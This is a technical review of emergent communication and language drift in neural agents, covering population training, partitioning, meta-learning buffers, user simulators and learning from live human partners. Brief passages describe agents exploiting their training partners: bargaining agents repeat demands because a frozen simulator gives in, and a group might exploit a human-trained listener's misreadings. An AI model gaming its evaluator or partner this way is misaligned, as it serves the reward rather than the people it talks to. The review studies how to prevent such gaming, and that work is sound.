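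Later experiments with discrete symbols mostly found no benefit from population size alone. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that in *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022), larger populations did not consistently generalize better to new objects or develop languages that new agents could learn more easily.

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, got a similar result in a game where the speaker describes an object with four attributes and the listener must reconstruct them. When all agents learned at the same speed, larger groups did not develop better languages. When the researchers gave each agent its own probability of being updated after a game, so that agents learned at different speeds, larger groups developed more structured languages,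 and the results varied less between runs.

Rita and colleagues also found that the speaker's learning speed relative to the listener's strongly affected the language, while their absolute speeds had little effect. This makes the missing control in Agarwal and colleagues' study more important, because their single questioner or answerer learned about three times as fast as each of its partners, whereas the two agents in the ordinary pair learned at the same speed. Rita and colleagues studied invented languages, however, so their result doesn't show how such a difference affects English.

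### Why many partners need not lead to one language

In *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) explain why population size often has little effect. In ordinary population training, a listener learns from every speaker it meets, so it can learn all their codes and the speakers never have to agree on one.

Suppose there are ten meanings but twenty words. Speaker 1 uses words 1 to 10, and speaker 2 uses words 11 to 20. Both listeners can learn all twenty words, so every pairing scores 1.0 even though the speakers share no words. In the ten-word game, speakers with different codes always use at least one word for different meanings, so the pairings cannot all score 1.0.

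The mathematics generalizes the example. Suppose every speaker trains with every listener, and let π_i(m|x) be the probability that speaker i sends message m for object x. A listener that cannot tell which of N speakers sent a message does best by applying Bayes' rule to their average:

$$\rho^*(x\mid m)=\frac{p(x)\,\bar\pi(m\mid x)}{\sum_y p(y)\,\bar\pi(m\mid y)},\qquad \bar\pi(m\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(m\mid x)$$

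Here p(x) is how often object x occurs, and ρ*(x|m) is the probability the listener gives to x after reading m. If all the listeners reach this optimum, the speakers' total reward depends only on their average behaviour, so a group of any size is solving the same kind of problem as one pair. The argument assumes that listeners have enough capacity and training to learn every code. If they don't, group size can still matter.

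Michel and colleagues' games had more than enough possible messages for each speaker to use a separate code. Messages could have ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which gives about ten trillion possibilities. Twenty speakers with entirely separate names for 10,000 objects would need only 200,000. English has a similar surplus of possible sentences, so an answerer could in principle learn several questioners' private dialects.

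Their remedy, called partitioning, changes which agents a listener learns from:

1. Join each speaker with one listener, so that together they form a single agent.
2. Let speakers send messages to other agents' listeners as well as to their own.
3. Reward a speaker whenever any of these listeners identifies the object.
4. Update each listener only on messages from its own speaker.

In the example with twenty words, listener 1 now learns only words 1 to 10. When speaker 2 sends word 14, listener 1 has to guess, and is right one time in ten. Speaker 2 therefore averages 0.55, from 1.0 with its own listener and 0.1 with listener 1. If speaker 2 adopts speaker 1's words, listener 1 understands it immediately, and speaker 2's average rises to 1.0 once its own listener learns the new words. Speaker 1 has the same incentive to adopt speaker 2's words, so the result can be either code or a mixture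 of the two.

Michel and colleagues tested this with 20 agents in a circle, each trained with its two neighbours. They then measured how often a listener picked the right object when paired with a training partner and when paired with an agent it had not trained with.

| Objects | Partners | Ordinary training | Partitioned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | From training | 97.1% | 99.8% |
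| Photographs | New | 5.4% | 96.2% |
| Objects with four attributes | From training | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Objects with four attributes | New | 7.8% | 40.4% |

Ordinary and partitioned training produce almost equal scores when agents play with their usual partners, but the scores differ in cross-play, when agents play with new partners. Cross-play results varied a lot between pairs, especially for the objects with attributes. With photographs, accuracy after ordinary training dropped sharply between agents just two places apart on the circle, while partitioned agents on opposite sides still succeeded about 95% of the time. In the ordinary circle, accuracy with new partners rose for the first ten passes, then fell as agents became more specialized to their neighbours.

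Partitioning also made group size matter. Groups of 20 developed more systematic languages than groups of five, meaning that similar objects more often got similar messages. But giving listeners even a 0.1 probability of learning from other speakers made the language less systematic, though accuracy stayed above 99%.

### Agents that understand themselves

Partitioning makes an agent's speech depend on what it can understand, which is normal for people but not for these networks. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied agents that both send and receive messages. Two agents move around a small grid with two items, and each agent sees the value of only one item. They succeed if they pick up the more valuable item at the same time. At every step, each agent can send one of four symbols.

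| Training | Success with another agent | Success with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, plus practice with copies of themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents | 97.7% | 94.4% |

In a pair, agent A can speak one code and understand another, as long as agent B does the reverse. A third agent makes this harder. If each agent can understand only one code, B and C must speak the same code for A to understand both, and A and C must speak the same code for B to understand both. All three must then speak and understand the same code, so each can also understand itself.

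This seems to conflict with Michel and colleagues' finding that listeners can learn many codes, but the conditions differ. An agent that sends four symbols one step at a time, with a bonus for finishing quickly, may have too little room for several codes. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues point to other differences between their setup and that of an earlier study in which larger groups had less similar languages. The earlier study used one-way messages and centralized training, while their agents communicate in both directions and learn independently.

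Which agents communicate with each other also affects whether a group shares a language. Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020), in *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, found that agents in networks with more global connections converge on shared codes instead of splitting into local dialects. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues arranged 15 agents in a ring and paired them only with their neighbours for training. Agents that also practised with copies of themselves could communicate with more distant agents, though less successfully as the distance grew. Without that practice, an agent's messages could resemble those of an agent it had never been paired with more than those of its neighbour.

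### Shared codes and human codes

These experiments show that a group can develop a shared language, and that whether it does depends on how the agents learn from one another as well as how many there are. They can't show that a group will stay close to English, because none of the languages started as English and nobody tested whether people could understand them. In the study by Tieleman and colleagues, even the codes that grouped similar concepts together were lists of numbers that a person could not read.

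In the ten-word game, four separate pairs can choose among about 1.7 × 10²⁶ combinations of codes. If they must all share one code, they still have 3,628,800 to choose from, the same number as a single pair or a larger group.

Partitioning suggests a way to favour the human code. Developers could add a listener that learns only from human descriptions. Speakers would then lose reward whenever they used a code this listener couldn't follow, even if the rest of the group had adopted it. Michel and colleagues found that agents' languages stayed systematic even when speakers practised only a little with other agents' listeners, so fairly rare contact with the human-trained listener might be enough. But this listener would have the same weakness as a frozen partner, because the group could learn to exploit whatever it misreads.

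## How can a population prepare an agent for people it has never met?

A group of partners prepares an agent for strangers only while its members differ. Suppose four listeners in the ten-word game each misread a different pair of words, and the speaker uses a few words oddly. Because all four listeners learn from that speaker, they lose their individual mistakes and pick up its odd usages, unless the speaker drops those usages first. The listeners end up responding alike, so the speaker learns no more from four than from one. A person who joins the game still has to cope with any odd usages that remain.

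Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, hypothesize that this loss of variety is why earlier populations failed to adapt to human language. They argue that random starting parameters make the agents different at first, but that with enough capacity and training the agents adapt to one another and settle on the same private conventions. They do not track variety in an ordinary population over time. The hypothesis cannot hold for every population, because the ring of agents that Michel and colleagues trained kept its local codes.

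Developers can keep partners different by training them in separate runs, saving copies of them before they change, or building partners of different kinds.

### Fifty separate runs

Lowe and colleagues trained 50 speaker–listener pairs separately on the photograph game, each from different random starting parameters. These different starting points were enough that, even after learning from 10,000 human captions, the agents disagreed in their predictions for many photographs and did slightly better with their own partners than with agents from other runs.

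The researchers then combined the 50 listeners in two ways. In an ensemble, each listener reads the caption and votes for a photograph, and the photograph with the most votes wins. In distillation, a new network, the student, learns to reproduce the listeners' predictions, and the developers can then discard the original 50.

Voting removes mistakes that the listeners don't share. If three listeners in the ten-word game have each swapped a different pair of words, and the pairs don't overlap, at most one of them misreads any given word, so the majority gets all ten right. If all three have swapped the same pair, the vote preserves the mistake.

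In the photograph game, a single pair trained with alternating supervised and reward updates beat a purely supervised listener on human captions from outside the training data. The student did significantly better than the single pair, and the ensemble did significantly better than the student. Lowe and colleagues show the accuracies only in a chart. They note that the ensemble is much less efficient because it runs every caption through 50 networks, while the student uses one.

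The test again used recorded captions, and Lowe and colleagues combined only listeners, leaving speakers for future work. Their result therefore does not show whether people would understand an agent trained this way.

A population also can't supply information that is missing from the human data. Suppose the recordings cover only four of the ten words. Reward training can assign meanings to the other six, because each remaining meaning needs its own word, but there are 6! = 720 ways to do this and only one matches human usage. Separate runs will settle on different assignments, and a vote among them will be right about one time in six for each missing word.

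Lowe and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the number of captions that the 50 pairs learned from at the start. With either 1,000 or 10,000 captions, the student could play well with agents from its own population it had not trained with. But the student from the 10,000-caption population understood human captions much better. An agent can do well with unfamiliar programs and still struggle with people if the programs all differ from people in similar ways.

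They also tested whether variety helps when the partners' languages have no special connection to the human one. The speaker described objects with six properties, each with ten possible values, and a made-up language with one word per value stood in for human language. One student learned from 50 languages with the same structure but randomly reassigned words, and then from examples of the target language. The other learned from 50 pairs that had started with examples of the target language. The first student needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy.

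Lowe and colleagues traced part of the problem to the order of training. When an agent first invents a code and then learns a few human words, the corrections can leave two words with the same meaning. If it learns the human words first, reward training matches the remaining words to the remaining meanings. Variety seems to help most when the partners' languages are all close to the one people speak.

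### Learning to pick up a partner's language

An agent could instead learn to adapt quickly to each new partner. In *Seeded self-play for language learning*, Gupta, Lowe and colleagues (2019) used meta-learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. They treated each partner as a separate task. A listener practised with a fixed set of speakers, each with its own language, and the researchers then counted how many examples it needed to reach 95% accuracy with a new speaker.

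With five speakers, the listener overfitted, and further training made it worse with new speakers. It needed fewer examples from a new speaker than an untrained listener did once it had practiced with more than ten. The speakers' languages were hand-coded and fixed, so the speakers couldn't adapt to the listener and form a shared code with it.

Gupta, Lowe and colleagues compared how many examples three listeners needed to learn a new language. A listener with random starting parameters needed 150, one that had practised with hand-coded languages needed 60, and one that had practised with other agents needed only 20. Those agents had started from examples of a single hand-coded language, which seems to have been the same language the listeners then had to learn. If so, the third listener had a considerable head start. All the languages were artificial, and the researchers describe the experiments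 as preliminary.

This fixed population became the main baseline in the 2021 study.

### A buffer of past partners

Gupta and colleagues wanted a population that would gain new members as training went on. They kept two buffers, one of past speakers and one of past listeners, and trained a meta-speaker and a meta-listener to play with everyone in them. The procedure works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary speaker and an ordinary listener on human captions, and put a copy of each in its buffer.
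2. Train the meta-listener with the speakers in the buffer, and the meta-speaker with the listeners.
3. Train the latest ordinary speaker for reward with the updated meta-listener, and the latest ordinary listener with the updated meta-speaker.
4. Return the two ordinary agents to the human captions for some supervised updates.
5. Add them to the buffers and go back to step 2, until the meta-agents stop improving.
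6. Fine-tune the meta-agents on the human captions before testing them.

In the final experiments, each cycle had 60 steps of meta-learning, 80 reward updates and 25 supervised updates. Each buffer held at most 200 agents. Once a buffer was full, random replacement kept it a uniform sample of all the agents so far.

Step 2 uses a method called MAML. For the meta-speaker, it minimizes

$$J(\vartheta)=\sum_{L\in B}\ell_L^{\text{test}}\big(\vartheta-\alpha\nabla\ell_L^{\text{trial}}(\vartheta)\big)$$

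Here ϑ stands for the meta-speaker's parameters, B is the buffer of listeners, and ℓ is a loss that is lower when the pair plays better. For each listener L, the method takes one trial learning step of size α on one set of pictures, then measures the loss with the adjusted parameters on a second set. Minimizing the total of these losses favours parameters that a single small step can adapt to any of the listeners.

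Step 6 is therefore important, even though it comes last. Human language in effect becomes one more partner, and the meta-agents adapt to it using the recorded captions.

The buffer also makes it harder for a new habit to take hold. Suppose the newest speaker has started to use "kite" for balloons. Half of the meta-listener's practice rewards it for accepting this if the buffer holds two speakers, but only 1/200 does if the buffer holds 200, and practice with the other speakers penalizes the change. The original speaker, which learned only from people, can eventually drop out. After 1,000 cycles, a uniform sample of 200 has about a 20% chance of still including it. Once it is gone, the buffer stays near English largely because every new member has just been retrained on the human captions.

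### What happened to the captions?

The researchers tried the method on two referential games. In one, the speaker described a photograph in English, and the listener had to find it among nine distractors. In the other, the speaker described an English sentence in German, and the listener had to find the sentence among fourteen similar ones. The agents learned from 5,000 human captions or translations and had a vocabulary of 100 words. Wang and colleagues found that such a small vocabulary gives some protection by itself.

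Gupta and colleagues scored the speakers' messages by their overlap with human references. In this table "one pair" means a single speaker and listener.

| Training | BLEU, English captions | BLEU, German sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| One pair, alternating reward and supervised updates | 26.1 | 21.7 |
| One pair, with students that imitate reward-trained teachers | 25.6 | 21.6 |
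| Fixed population with meta-learning | 25.4 | 21.1 |
| Random pairing, some agents reset to their supervised state | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Growing buffer with meta-learning | 29.3 | 25.2 |

The fixed population did slightly worse than a single pair with alternating updates, so having many partners did not by itself improve the captions. The growing buffer did best in both games.

The second-best method used no meta-learning. Its agents met at random, and the researchers occasionally reset some of them to the network that had learned only from people. This method gained 4.2 points over supervised training on photographs, compared with 5.1 for the growing buffer. However, BLEU scores may overstate how well these speakers write. Where a person mentioned people on roller skates and a white car, one speaker wrote "A group of people with roller skates road car road car...".

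In the German game, sampling gave the supervised speaker much of the same improvement without any reward training. It scored 20.8 when it always chose the most likely next word and 24.6 when it sampled from the 40 most likely, 0.6 below the growing buffer. The reward-trained speakers all chose the most likely word, so they might have gained from sampling too.

### Tests with strangers

Gupta and colleagues then replaced the partners with 45 undergraduate and graduate students. In the photograph game, each speaker agent wrote captions for human listeners in 1,000 games, and each listener agent played 400 games with human speakers. The students didn't know whether their partner was a person or a program and never played with the same agent twice in a row, so they had little chance to learn an agent's quirks.

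The agents from the growing buffer beat all the others, both as speakers and as listeners, and came closest to the success rate of two people playing together. The agents ranked in the same order in the German game. The paper shows the human scores only as bars, so the exact size of the lead isn't clear. At success rates around 75%, the difference between two speakers tested on 1,000 games each has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the difference between two listeners tested on 400 games each has a margin of about 6. The German tests used only 100 messages per agent, which raises the margin to about 12 points.

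Filtering made the tests with human speakers easier. The researchers showed each student's description to five other students and discarded it unless at least four of the five games ended the same way. They also applied a BLEU threshold of 30 against the recorded caption, while the best trained speaker averaged 29.3. These filters would tend to remove descriptions from people who describe pictures in an unusual way, who would be a hard test for an agent meant to cope with strangers. The comparison between agents is still fair because all of them heard the filtered descriptions, but their scores may be higher than they would be with unselected people.

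Cross-play supported the same conclusion. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds and paired every meta-speaker with every meta-listener. Partners from the same run did best, but those from different runs did almost as well. With the fixed population, performance varied a great deal, and agents did much better with their own partners.

The agents could also handle pictures from a different collection. In games between programs, those trained on MSCOCO photographs found 70.2% of targets in Flickr8k, compared with 59.7% for supervised agents. They also beat supervised agents trained on Flickr8k itself, which scored 65.3%.

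One speaker misidentified a black bear in the road, describing it as "A black dog crossing the road with cars". Adding more listeners would not obviously help with such errors, because they had nothing to do with partners.

### Variety or more practice with human data?

The growing buffer gave the agents more varied partners, but every new partner also went back to training on the human captions, and the meta-agents were fine-tuned on those captions at the end. Any of these could explain the better results with people.

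The single pair with alternating updates roughly shows how much repeated supervision helps without a population. It gained 1.9 BLEU points on photographs, a little over a third of the growing buffer's gain. The rest of the buffer's gain cannot all be attributed to the variety in its population, because the two methods also differ in meta-learning, amount of computation and perhaps final fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues describe fine-tuning their own meta-agents but do not say whether they also fine-tuned the agents trained with other methods.

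They also tested reduced versions of the method. All these tests measured success between programs.

- When new agents trained with a randomly chosen partner from the buffer instead of a meta-agent, accuracy fell.
- When the researchers reset the meta-agents before each round, so that they learned from scratch every time, accuracy fell further.
- When they replaced the separate supervised phase with a penalty for diverging from the supervised agent, accuracy hardly changed.

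The last version changes how the human data enters training, but no version omits that data, skips the final fine-tuning, or fills the buffer with 200 near-identical agents. Using near-identical agents would be the most direct test of whether variety matters.

Some evidence suggests that the buffer became more varied as it grew. The meta-listener's accuracy differed more from one speaker to another, and the gap between the best and worst speakers widened. But old speakers stay in the buffer while new ones improve, so the spread could grow just because the buffer contains both good and bad speakers. This measure would also count two speakers as the same if they had equal accuracy but used quite different words.

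Other work supports the importance of the human data. *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (2020) reports that the kind of supervised loss Lowe and colleagues used is crucial when data is limited. The resets in the second-best method also work by returning agents to their supervised state. A reasonable reading is that the human data kept the language recognizable and the population improved on what the data alone could do. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from variety.

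### Several simulated users

The same reasoning applies to user simulators. Suppose the three listeners from the earlier example, each of which swapped a different pair of words, are frozen and a speaker trains with all of them. For a word that one listener misreads, the human usage succeeds with two of the three listeners and the swapped usage with one, so the speaker does best to keep the human code. It will average 8 out of 10 with its partners, because each misreads two words, but 10 out of 10 with people. A speaker trained with just one of these listeners would score 10 out of 10 with that listener and 8 out of 10 with people.

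Strategies can work in the same way. The bargaining agents of Lewis and colleagues learned to repeat demands because their frozen partner tended to give in. Suppose a simulator accepts an 8-point demand with probability 0.3 each time the agent makes it. Asking up to five times is then worth 6.7 points on average ($8\times(1-0.7^5)$), more than the 6 points guaranteed by a compromise. A second simulator is equally likely to accept at first but walks away if the agent repeats the demand, so insisting is worth only 2.4 points. An agent that meets both equally often averages 4.5 points by insisting, so it should compromise.

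This works only if the simulators fail in different ways. The survey *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) describes several designs of user simulator for systems that help users with tasks. An agenda-based simulator keeps the user's goal in a stack-like list and follows hand-written rules. A neural simulator learns from recorded dialogues and writes its replies word by word. A variational simulator adds a hidden random variable to make its behaviour more varied. Rules and recordings are likely to lead to different mistakes, so a mixture of these designs should be harder to exploit than several copies of one network.

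The survey also describes simulators that continue to learn for reward together with the dialogue system. These bring back the problem of joint training.

Researchers have already trained dialogue systems with more than one simulator. *Multi-trait User Simulation with Adaptive Decoding for Conversational Task Assistants* (2024) cites one such paper, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), whose title begins *One cannot stand for everyone!*

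For language models, the easiest way to get variety is to prompt one model with different personas. Suh and colleagues found that this helped less than fine-tuning a simulator on real users' messages, so realism mattered more in their comparison than prompted variety. Personas played by one model also share its habits. If the model always gives its order number without being asked when it plays a customer, it may do the same when it plays an impatient one. Suh and colleagues did not combine several fine-tuned simulators, which might have provided both realism and variety.

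### The cost of a population

Training 50 separate pairs takes about 50 times as much computation as training one, not counting distillation. The runs are independent, so a developer with enough hardware can do them all at once, and a failed run does not affect the others. With distillation, almost all of the extra computation happens during training, while an ensemble needs extra computation for every message.

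Training with a growing buffer is harder to run in parallel because each new partner depends on the meta-agents from the previous round. If every meta-learning step visits every partner, as the formula implies, 60 steps with a full buffer require 12,000 adaptations per meta-agent per cycle, while a new partner needs only 105 updates. Gupta and colleagues found that two simpler methods related to MAML gave similar accuracy, so developers can avoid some of this computation.

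They name the buffer as a limitation. Two full buffers hold 400 networks, which is manageable for the small networks in these games. But 400 complete copies of a seven-billion-parameter model like the one Wright and Suhr trained would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

In the full method, the speakers and the meta-listener train each other, while the listeners and the meta-speaker form a separate training loop. Training was less stable when the researchers connected the two loops by letting new speakers and listeners train with random members of the opposite buffer. They attribute the instability to the dependence between the loops and leave further analysis to future work.

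Training with a population did not lower the agents' success with each other, at least compared with supervised training. On Flickr8k, agents trained and tested on the same collection found 78.9% of targets with the growing buffer and 65.3% with supervised training alone. A comparison with a pair free to invent its own language is a fairer test of whether keeping messages intelligible reduces success. Such a pair, trained without captions, was better at finding photographs than agents trained with the growing buffer and 2,000 human captions, although its messages had a BLEU score of about zero. With 5,000 captions, the growing-buffer agents did better than the pair.

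## What happens when people are the partners during training?

A speaker that trains with people gets its reward from the listeners it is meant for. There is no model imitating a human listener whose mistakes it could exploit, and its score with its training partners is also its score with people. But people are slow and expensive to train with, and they learn from the speaker while it learns from them.

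Studies of this kind work in rounds:

1. Train a first model on a small set of recordings of people doing the task.
2. Deploy it, and leave it unchanged while it plays a few hundred or a few thousand games with people.
3. Turn what the people did, or the feedback they gave, into a reward for each message or action.
4. Retrain the model on everything collected so far.
5. Deploy the new model and go back to step 3.

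In each round, the games that supply the new rewards for training also test how well the current model does with people.

Ordinary policy gradients such as REINFORCE need far more games than this. REINFORCE averages over messages the current model would send, so it needs new messages after each update. A program can quickly play more games, but in the first study below, a round of human play produced fewer than 2,000 instructions, enough for about 120 small updates of 16 instructions each. The rewards are also noisy, since a person may misread a good message or guess correctly after a bad one.

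Researchers therefore keep every example, train on it many times, and treat the task as a contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward for that action only, ignoring any effect on later decisions. This makes the training very similar to supervised learning, which works better with a few thousand examples.

### Writing instructions for people

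In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) trained a program to tell people where to go. They used CerealBar, a game in which a leader and a follower move around a 3D landscape collecting cards. The pair scores a point for each set of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number. The leader sees the whole map, while the follower sees only part of it and depends on the leader's written instructions.

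The program played the leader, with people as followers. A fixed planning routine chose the cards and the follower's route, and a neural network put the route into words. The network had been trained on 7,147 examples from 360 games between people.

After carrying out an instruction, the follower saw the path they had taken on a map, but not the path the program had planned. They then answered two yes-or-no questions: had they followed every part of the instruction and found everything correct, and was it grammatical? Kojima and colleagues turned the answers and the path into training examples:

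- If either answer was no, the instruction became a negative example for the planned route.
- If both answers were yes, it became a positive example for the route the person actually took.
- If both answers were yes and the person had also done what the program planned, it became a positive example for the planned route as well.

The second rule provides more information from a misunderstanding than a plain reward would. Suppose the speaker in the ten-word game sends word 4 for meaning 7, and the person picks meaning 4. A reward of zero rules out only meaning 7 for word 4, leaving nine possible meanings. Recording the person's choice shows directly what word 4 means to people.

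The network then learns from all N examples by following

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,y_i\,\nabla\log P_\theta(x_i\mid s_i,\rho_i),\qquad c_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i=+1\\[4pt] \dfrac{P_\theta(x_i\mid s_i,\rho_i)}{P_{\text{old}}(x_i\mid s_i,\rho_i)} & \text{if } y_i=-1\end{cases}$$

Here x_i is an instruction, s_i is the state of the game, ρ_i is a route, and y_i is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. P_θ is the probability the network now assigns to the instruction, and P_old is the probability it assigned when the program sent the instruction.

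For positive examples, this is supervised training. Negative examples need the weight c_i because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Without the weight, training could keep improving the total by pushing the probability of one bad instruction from a millionth to a billionth, even if everything else got worse. Since $P\,\nabla\log P=\nabla P$, the weighted step for a negative example is $-\nabla P_\theta/P_{\text{old}}$. This lowers the probability itself, which can't go below zero. Kojima and colleagues found that training on negative examples without the weight made the system largely unusable.

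They ran 14 rounds of about 103 games each, for a total of 1,445 games and 27,031 instructions.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions carried out as planned | 44.7% | 79.3% |
| The same, for plans with three cards | 1.6% | 32.9% |
| Followers found everything correct | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| Followers found the instruction grammatical | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| Average game score | 4.5 | 10.4 |

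The grammar question penalized structural drift directly, so the rise in grammaticality is not surprising. The questions were not essential to the rest of the improvement. In a separate seven-round comparison, Kojima and colleagues labelled one system's instructions only by whether the person had done what the program planned. People carried out its instructions about as successfully as those of the system that also used the questions, though they judged fewer of its instructions correct.

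### Was this drift or improvement?

Over the 14 rounds, the program's instructions became shorter and its vocabulary shrank, though Kojima and colleagues show both trends only as charts. An instruction counted as faulty if the person did not carry it out as planned or answered "no" to a question about it. The share of faulty instructions fell from 68.5% to 26.8%. The researchers also classified the errors in 100 faulty instructions from the first round and 100 from the last. Multiplying each error's frequency in these samples by the share of faulty instructions in that round gives a rough estimate of how often the error occurred among all instructions.

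| Error | Round 1 | Round 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or extra cards | 51% | 10% |
| Wrong direction | 21% | 9% |
| Wrong action or condition | 19% | 4% |
| Irrelevant landmark | 9% | under 1% |
| Implausible instruction | 8% | under 1% |
| Too little detail | 5% | 7% |

The early model had evidently been using some of the lost words wrongly. Lack of detail is the only error that did not become rarer. Its rise from 5% to 7% is well within sampling error, but the true figure is probably higher, because the count leaves out vague instructions that happened to work. Kojima and colleagues noticed that the program dropped landmarks a follower needed to find a card. They suggest that people may compensate by exploring, which the reward doesn't measure. The second rule may even encourage vagueness, because if a person wanders off and finds nothing wrong, the vague instruction becomes a positive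 example for wherever they went.

Another cause may be that the model trains more and more on its own sentences. It wrote with a setting that in effect squares the probabilities of the possible next words and rescales them. If the model gives "get" a 60% chance and "grab" 40%, it writes "get" 69% of the time. A model trained only on those sentences would write "get" about 83% of the time in the next round, even if followers understood both words equally well. Kojima and colleagues slowed this process by keeping the original human instructions in the training data. Negative examples seemed to help too, since vocabulary and instruction length fell faster in a system that learned only from positive ones.

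The change was therefore mostly improvement, with some drift. The instructions moved towards a narrower range than people use, and a few lost detail that followers needed. But people's success in carrying them out rose by almost 35 percentage points, which would be unlikely if the program were developing a private code. Some of the shortening may also be human-like, because people shorten their descriptions when they play such games repeatedly. Having human leaders play alongside the program would have shown how much of it was.

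### Learning to follow people's instructions

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) reversed the roles, so people led and the agent followed. The agent started from 8,790 instructions in 456 recorded games. While it moved, the leader could press a button to approve or disapprove. The leader could also stop a bad attempt, which counted as disapproval.

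A person who presses a button to approve or disapprove may be reacting to the current step or an earlier one. Suhr and Artzi subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of each press to allow for reaction time, then added up the presses between one step and the next. A step's reward was +1 if approval outweighed disapproval and −1 if the reverse. This gave 63.1% of steps a reward. Giving each remaining step the next reward, if one came within eight steps, raised the share to 82.2%. About 7% of rewards were wrong, with or without this addition.

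Over 11 rounds, people played 3,368 games and wrote 46,573 instructions. Other workers judged that the agent carried out 66.7% of the instructions correctly at the start and 82.1% by the end, with little gain after the sixth round. Leaders agreed that the agent had completed all their tasks in 27.7% of games at the start and 59.8% at the end.

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) took feedback from people's messages instead of from buttons. Their agent was IDEFICS2, an eight-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. A person described three to five targets among ten tangrams, which are abstract shapes made from the same seven pieces, and the model selected or deselected shapes over up to 20 turns. The person's next message, such as "good" or "try again", showed whether they were satisfied. After each round, a copy of the original model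 classified these reactions, and the researchers fine-tuned the agent on the choices people had approved.

The agent started with only 25 games between people. After six rounds, it completed 82% of its games, up from 31%, while pairs of people completed all of theirs. Its understanding of single messages improved less. The agent's choice in a given turn matched a human judge's 31% of the time at the start and 53% at the end. The speaker can correct a wrong choice during the conversation, so an agent can misread many messages and still finish the game.

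The two studies had different results on whether learning from disapproval helps. In a shorter experiment by Suhr and Artzi, an agent that learned from approval alone improved more slowly and reached 76.8% in the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for one that also learned from disapproval. Chen and colleagues got their best results from approval alone. They suggest that a negative reward provides little information when there are many possible actions, because it doesn't show which action would have been better.

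In both studies, people did the talking, so the results can't show whether an agent's own messages would stay human.

### When the speaker hears human descriptions

In *COGEN*, Gul and Artzi (2024) trained IDEFICS2 as both speaker and listener in a referential game with one target among ten similar tangrams. Training began with 104 successful games between people. The model then played with people, and the number of games in each role rose from 2,000 in the first round to 3,500 in the fourth.

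A speaker that learns only from feedback trains on its own sentences. Gul and Artzi warn that its language may then drift even while people understand it better. They tried to prevent this by coupling the two roles in two ways:

- **Shared data.** When a person describes a shape and the model picks the right one, the person's description also becomes a training example for the model as speaker. Descriptions by the model that people understood are likewise used to train it as a listener.
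- **Joint inference.** As speaker, the model drafts several descriptions and ranks them by how likely it would be, as listener, to pick the target. This resembles the rerankers of Lazaridou and colleagues, with the model acting as its own listener. As listener, it also considers how likely it would be to describe each candidate in the person's words.

Gul and Artzi deployed coupled and uncoupled versions at the same time. They compared each version's descriptions with human ones using MAUVE, a score for how similar two collections of text are.

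| Version | People find the target, round 1 | People find the target, round 4 | Resemblance to human descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 48.5% | 61.0% | Fell |
| Coupled | 52.0% | 78.1% | Rose |

As Gul and Artzi had warned, the uncoupled speaker's language became less like people's even as they understood it better, by more than 12 points. The captioner that Dessì and colleagues tuned against CLIP showed the same pattern. Live play rewards success with people but doesn't directly reward resemblance to human language.

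Sharing data made the most difference to the wording, and joint inference helped further. The coupled version also learned faster. By its second round, with less than a third as much interaction data, it did better than the uncoupled version at the end of training. Sharing data gives the speaker more examples overall as well as more human ones, so it isn't clear how much of the gain in accuracy came from the human language.

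Coupling did not stop the narrowing that Kojima and colleagues observed. Every version used fewer different words over time, and far fewer than people did, although the coupled version lost the fewest. The uncoupled version also became more likely to describe a shape the same way regardless of the other shapes. Such a description may be true of several of the other shapes too. Gul and Artzi call this part of their analysis rudimentary.

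The resemblance score may have a weakness too. The same group of workers took part throughout, and the human descriptions came from games in the same rounds as the model's. If people picked up phrases from the model, the two sets of descriptions would have grown more alike even if the model hadn't changed.

### Did people adapt to the agent?

The main objection to all this evidence is that people may learn the speaker's altered use of words, as another model can in joint training. In the ten-word game, regular players may work out that a speaker has swapped two words, and training then no longer pushes the speaker to undo the swap.

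Wang, Liang and Manning (2016), in *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, built a game around this kind of adaptation. In SHRDLURN, a person types commands for rearranging coloured blocks to a computer that starts with no knowledge of language. The computer offers a ranked list of possible results, the person scrolls to the intended one, and the computer immediately learns from the choice. They paid 100 Mechanical Turk workers $3 each to train separate copies, and collected 10,223 commands.

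Many players became terser and more consistent over time. "Remove the red ones" turned into "Remove red", and one player who used "the" in each of the first 20 commands never used it in the last 75. One of the most successful players wrote commands like "rem cy pos 1". Five players invented their own languages, and another taught the computer Polish. On average, the intended result was 7.4 places down the list, excluding 22 players who typed mostly nonsense and found their results by scrolling.

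A computer that had learned one player's abbreviations, or Polish, would clearly be of little use to most other players, and its partner score would drop immediately with a new player. Wang and colleagues did not test this by having players swap computers.

The deployment studies are less exposed to this because each model changes only between rounds and, like an agent in a population, has many partners. Suhr and Artzi also limited each worker to about eight games per agent per round, so no small group could dominate the data. When they compared several agents, each worker cycled through all of them in a random order. Workers could still gain long experience over many rounds, however. Suhr and Artzi qualified 108 workers in all, so the 3,368 games in the main experiment come to at least 31 per worker on average.

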